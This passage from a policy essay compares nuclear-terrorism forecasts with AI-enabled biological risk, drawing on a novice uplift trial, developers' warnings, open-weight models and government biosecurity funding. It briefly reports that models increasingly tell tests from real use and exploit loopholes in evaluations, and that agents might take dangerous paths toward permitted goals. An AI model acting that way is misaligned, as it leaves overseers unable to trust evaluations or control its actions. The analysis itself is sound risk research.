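| Actual result, core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Actual result, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no statistically significant difference to completion of the core sequence. It seems to have helped with growing cells, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and people who used it got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

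Only four people with AI and five without it finished the work, too few for the trial to show much about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The forecasters had expected AI to raise the success rate by a factor of 2.25, which the data do not rule out. But they badly underestimated how hard the work was, since their figures implied that about 21 of the people with AI would finish. Forecasters of nuclear terrorism may have made a similar mistake by treating the knowledge of how to build a bomb as most of the work.

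The models in the trial ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous biological requests, and most novices still failed. So in mid-2025, the filters were probably not what kept untrained people from making a virus. The result also somewhat supports the idea that attempts would fail for ordinary practical reasons.

This result does not justify the same comfort in 2026. The researchers warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them are both improving. However, the trial probably overstated what novices could do alone, because the researchers gave participants a working laboratory and supplies that an attacker would have to find. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. This suggests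 that a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. The finding is not very reassuring, because better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can give someone manual skill.

Modest help from AI could also add up. Mueller gave a terrorist group even odds at each of twenty hurdles, or about one chance in a million overall. If AI raised the odds at every hurdle from 50 to 60 percent, the overall chance would be 38 times higher, but still only about one in 27,000. The calculation therefore supports both the view that small gains matter and the view that the danger remains remote. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates the danger into the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm it does, much as Bunn did for nuclear terrorism. It predicts that AI-assisted planning will lower the barriers further, but is much less sure how AI will affect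 the way groups coordinate. Its forecasts use phrases such as "likely or probable", which will be hard to score afterwards.

### Skilled people and lesser harms

Developers now express more worry than the trial result would suggest. In December 2025 OpenAI described one model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which it called its strongest biology model, with the protections it uses for potentially dangerous systems. It added that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", where uplift is the extra ability a person gains from the model.

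In exercises with biologists, Google and Anthropic have found that models generally speed up experts' work but confuse novices. Experts can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about beginners. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a legitimate case in which scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infect only bacteria.

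In the nuclear case, al-Qaeda met two Pakistani scientists who could not provide the uranium. A skilled biologist with a grievance would be a more dangerous recruit, because he or she may already have a laboratory and access to materials. The danger would then come from a much smaller number of professionals rather than a huge number of amateurs, and sceptics can point out that professionals have hardly ever attacked anyone.

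A company that warns about its own model risks lawsuits and regulation, which is a reason to believe the warning, but it is also advertising the model's power. Allison had no product to sell, and his advocacy still made his numbers hard to take at face value. Independent trials are therefore better evidence than companies' ratings of their own models, but there are fewer of them.

The clearest harms from AI so far are smaller and mostly involve computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyber-attacks, and underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to people with little skill. A March 2026 article in War on the Rocks argued that much of the smaller-scale violence will involve freely available models, which receive less attention than the largest companies' systems. A 2026 opinion article in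 Breaking Defense urged AI laboratories to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

Such harms are not obviously steps towards a catastrophe. Stealing uranium was a step towards a bomb because every bomb required some, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan a shooting is no closer to a biological weapon. A sceptic would say that these cases repeat the pattern of the Islamic State, which mostly used guns and explosives. A worried reader would answer that violent people are getting used to asking AI for help, and will ask for more help as AI becomes more capable.

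Glazzard and colleagues make the general sceptical argument that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable tools that are close at hand. Tech Against Terrorism accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because it considers a powerful model that runs privately without safeguards to be such a tool. I find this convincing about the software, but an unrestricted model does not make the weapon cheap or reliable. The organisation tested 27 models and found that nearly a third of the answers gave real help towards weapons or mass-casualty attacks, beyond what an ordinary search would return. That is an alarming measure of what models will write, but given the results of the laboratory trial, it is a poor guide to what a reader could do with the answers.

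### Whether safeguards explain the quiet years

A developer who has added safeguards can always credit them with the absence of a disaster. Allison could defend his forecast in the same way because he had made it conditional. The uranium stores Bunn described allow a partial check on this defence, because they were badly guarded and terrorists apparently still never robbed them.

Open-weight models offer a similar check. If safeguards on closed models were the main thing preventing a catastrophe, one would be likely to occur with open models, whose safeguards users can remove. Nobody has publicly linked a mass-casualty biological attack to an open model, which suggests that safeguards are not the main reason a catastrophe has not happened so far. This check is weaker than the one for uranium because the unguarded stores existed for decades, whereas open models have only recently come close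 to the most advanced systems, and any attack would take time to prepare.

The safeguards could still become more important. If the trial's novices failed because they couldn't do the work, filters made little difference to them. Refusals matter more with a skilled person, who can do the work and so has more to gain from good answers. Besides refusing, a company that runs a closed model can cut off a user it notices acting suspiciously and alert the authorities.

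Evidence on whether AI safeguards work would resemble the missing evidence about guards at nuclear sites. A confession or seized messages might show that a plotter gave up because a model refused, or switched to an open model and went on. A developer could also publish how often it blocks serious requests and what happened to the people involved. Anthropic's five cases are a start, but a few cases chosen by the company cannot show how often its safeguards fail.

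### Acts that no person intended

Almost everything above concerns people who misuse AI, but some people also fear that an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on its own, will do serious harm that nobody asked for. Nuclear terrorism has no equivalent, because uranium does not act on its own. The finding that few groups want mass death has no bearing on this risk, since an agent's errors or unwanted goals would come from its training and instructions.

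There is also no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials, running unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent or releasing one, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026. The article's concern is that AI agents with broad research goals, outside tools and weak supervision might take a dangerous path while pursuing a permitted aim.

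A short record is even less informative for agents, because companies have only recently given them such freedom, and the years in which AI mostly answered questions involved almost no exposure to this risk. Tests do not easily fill the gap. Inspectors who tested the locks on a uranium store could assume that the locks would work the same way after they left, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations.

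The AI case is more hopeful than the nuclear one in two ways, at least for agents that run on closed models. Developers can record what these agents do, so their lesser failures should leave better evidence than most uranium thefts did, provided that companies disclose them. Developers can also switch these agents off. When someone runs an agent on an open-weight model, only that person can monitor or stop it.

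### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on limited evidence, their policies may be ineffective or even harmful, but if they wait for better evidence, society may be exposed to the danger. History illustrates both risks. Fear of nuclear terrorism helped make the case for the Iraq war, but it also prompted funding for the removal of uranium from Ukraine. The removal seemed a modest precaution in 2012, but looked very wise after Russia's invasion ten years later.

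DNA screening, like the removal of uranium, would be useful whichever forecast was right, because it would hinder even a skilled attacker who did not use AI. David Manheim, who founded an organisation that works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the vast majority of measures to reduce biological risk have nothing to do with AI. RAND similarly recommends a layered defence, as Levi did for nuclear terrorism: controlling access to dangerous information, keeping materials from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack fast enough to discourage the next one.

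Governments have started to fund these layers. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026 with £100 million of public funds and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The lab will also use AI to speed up research on medicines and vaccines, which would help against natural epidemics too. Sella Nevo of RAND argues that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now". The same argument applied to Soviet warheads in 1991, when Nunn and Lugar had good reason to hurry.

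Limits on open-weight models are a harder choice, because people would lose much more. Researchers, small companies and governments that cannot build their own models rely on open ones, and RAND calls them a central part of the AI ecosystem. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system in which the openness of a release would depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. There is some value in waiting, because a company cannot take back a model once it has published it. But the harm from waiting grows with every useful model that people go without. Governments could justify guarding uranium without knowing how large the risk was, but to decide how much openness to give up, they need a much better estimate of the risk than three years without a catastrophe can provide.
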